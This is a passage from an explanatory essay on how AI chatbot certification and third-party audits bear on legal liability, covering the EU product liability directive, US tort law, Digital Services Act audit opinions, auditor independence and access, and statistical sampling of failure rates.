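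A violation rate of 0.1% allows 365,000 violations a year. If one in 10,000 of these led to an injury that qualified for compensation, the operator would face about 37 valid claims a year while its certificate remained correct.

The test records could even help the people making those claims. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which might include earlier tests that the chatbot failed or conversations on which the reviewers disagreed. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works.

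The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves, so a person whom hiring software wrongly rejected would need to sue under another law. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

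### Compliance as evidence in the United States

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of due care, not as a complete defense. Like the EU directive, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, gives more weight to a violation than to compliance. A product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation was meant to reduce. If the product complies, a court should consider that but may still find a defect, because safety regulations often set a minimum and a careful company sometimes has to do more.

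SB 243 likewise doesn't relieve an operator of its duties under other laws. A family could therefore sue the chatbot operator for negligence even if the operator's protocol satisfied the statute. The operator could use its clean sample as evidence that it had been careful. The family could ask why it hadn't tested more conversations with people in crisis, since the 30 in that sample support an upper bound no tighter than 9.5% on the failure rate for this group.

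Compliance carries more weight in some cases. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm, but an injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. Federal approval can also block a claim altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the catheter's design under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale and Congress had barred states from adding different requirements.

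The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of that kind. General-purpose chatbots don't go through any comparable federal approval, so an operator's private certificate wouldn't block a claim in this way.

### Audit opinions under the Digital Services Act

A certificate reports only a pass or a fail, but auditors can give a more detailed answer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, and gives one of three opinions. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion on some point must explain why.

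An AI auditor could report the results of a statistical test in a similar way. The examples in the table assume a tolerated rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence.

| Auditor's answer | Meaning | Chatbot test that might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complies | 3,000 clean conversations, for an upper bound of 0.1% |
| Positive with comments | The company complies, and the auditor has remarks that don't substantially affect the result | The same result, with advice to give reviewers clearer instructions about role-play |
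| Negative | The company doesn't comply | Ten violations in 3,000 conversations, so the true rate is at least 0.18% |
| No conclusion, with reasons | The auditor can't tell | 500 clean conversations, for an upper bound of 0.6% |

A simple pass or fail would hide the situation in the last row, where a chatbot with 500 clean conversations doesn't qualify for a certificate for 0.1%, but nobody has shown that it exceeds that rate either.

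Auditors reach these opinions with "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence. It doesn't correspond to a stated error probability such as 5%, partly because auditors can't use sampling to judge compliance with many of the duties, for example whether a company took its risk assessment seriously.

A negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need to look at the individual conclusions. A company with anything short of a positive opinion has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. A positive opinion doesn't prevent the Commission from investigating the company and finding a breach.

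### Who pays the certifier and who chooses it

PIP chose its own notified body, as the rules allowed, and many providers under the AI Act can do the same. But for systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the text of Article 43 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A certifier that depends on its clients for fees has a reason not to upset them. The Digital Services Act limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the platform still pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, must agree not to do so in the following year, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

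By contrast, a certifier that expects to be held liable for its mistakes has a reason to check more carefully, though it may also charge more or refuse risky clients. If 10,000 women each received the average award in the French appeal, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €166 million, probably far more than it earned from certifying PIP.

Hiring several auditors and publishing only a passing result is another way of retesting until the system passes. If five honest auditors separately test a chatbot whose true failure rate is just above the limit, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will wrongly certify it. A public register of every audit a developer commissions, including those it abandons, would expose this practice.

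Under the EU AI Act's *Article 32*, a certifier that meets the relevant harmonized standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for notified bodies, to the extent that the standards cover them. A provider could therefore rely on one presumption about its system and another about the body that assessed it. Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes industrial equipment, cite a warning that there may be too few notified bodies for AI safety components. A shortage would make it harder for providers to find a lenient one, but could also delay assessments.

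The White House accord leaves the choice almost entirely to the companies. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess AI systems, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and would benefit from rules that favored accredited firms. The criticism still seems correct, since two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

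### What an auditor can see

Even an independent auditor can't do much with poor access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable.

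Maurice Chiodo, who has audited AI companies, called the proposal "extremely naive". He argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. But auditors who share an office with the staff may become their friends and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, fears that auditors will be captured in this way, and expects companies to redact information for political and commercial reasons.

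These objections apply most strongly to judgments about a company's culture and decisions, which require long contact with its staff. Testing the chatbot's failure rate requires much less contact. The auditor has to draw the conversations itself from complete records, label them without the operator's help, and compare the number of records with an independent figure such as the operator's billing data. If the operator picks the 3,000 conversations, the auditor is in the position TÜV Rheinland was in when it relied on PIP's documents.

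### The case for outside audits and the objections

The main argument for outside audits is that a company assessing its own product has a reason to stop looking once the results are good. An outsider may also notice risks the company has overlooked. Desai adds that buyers of AI systems need to know who did an assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Otherwise, readers may mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. A firm that helped design a company's controls may also be too generous in judging them.

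Desai welcomes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which auditors repeat every three months. The service addresses a weakness of audits that examine only paperwork, though Desai works in the same business.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law requires a bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't set a result that the tool must achieve, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply.

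Skilled auditors are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Small developers might be unable to afford such a team, and Desai concedes that expensive audits could exclude them.

The legal effect of an audit should be proportionate to what the auditor checked. If an auditor drew its own random sample and found a bound below a publicly chosen limit, a law could reasonably presume that the system met that limit, while leaving regulators and injured people free to prove otherwise. If the auditor only read the company's policies, the presumption should cover only those policies.
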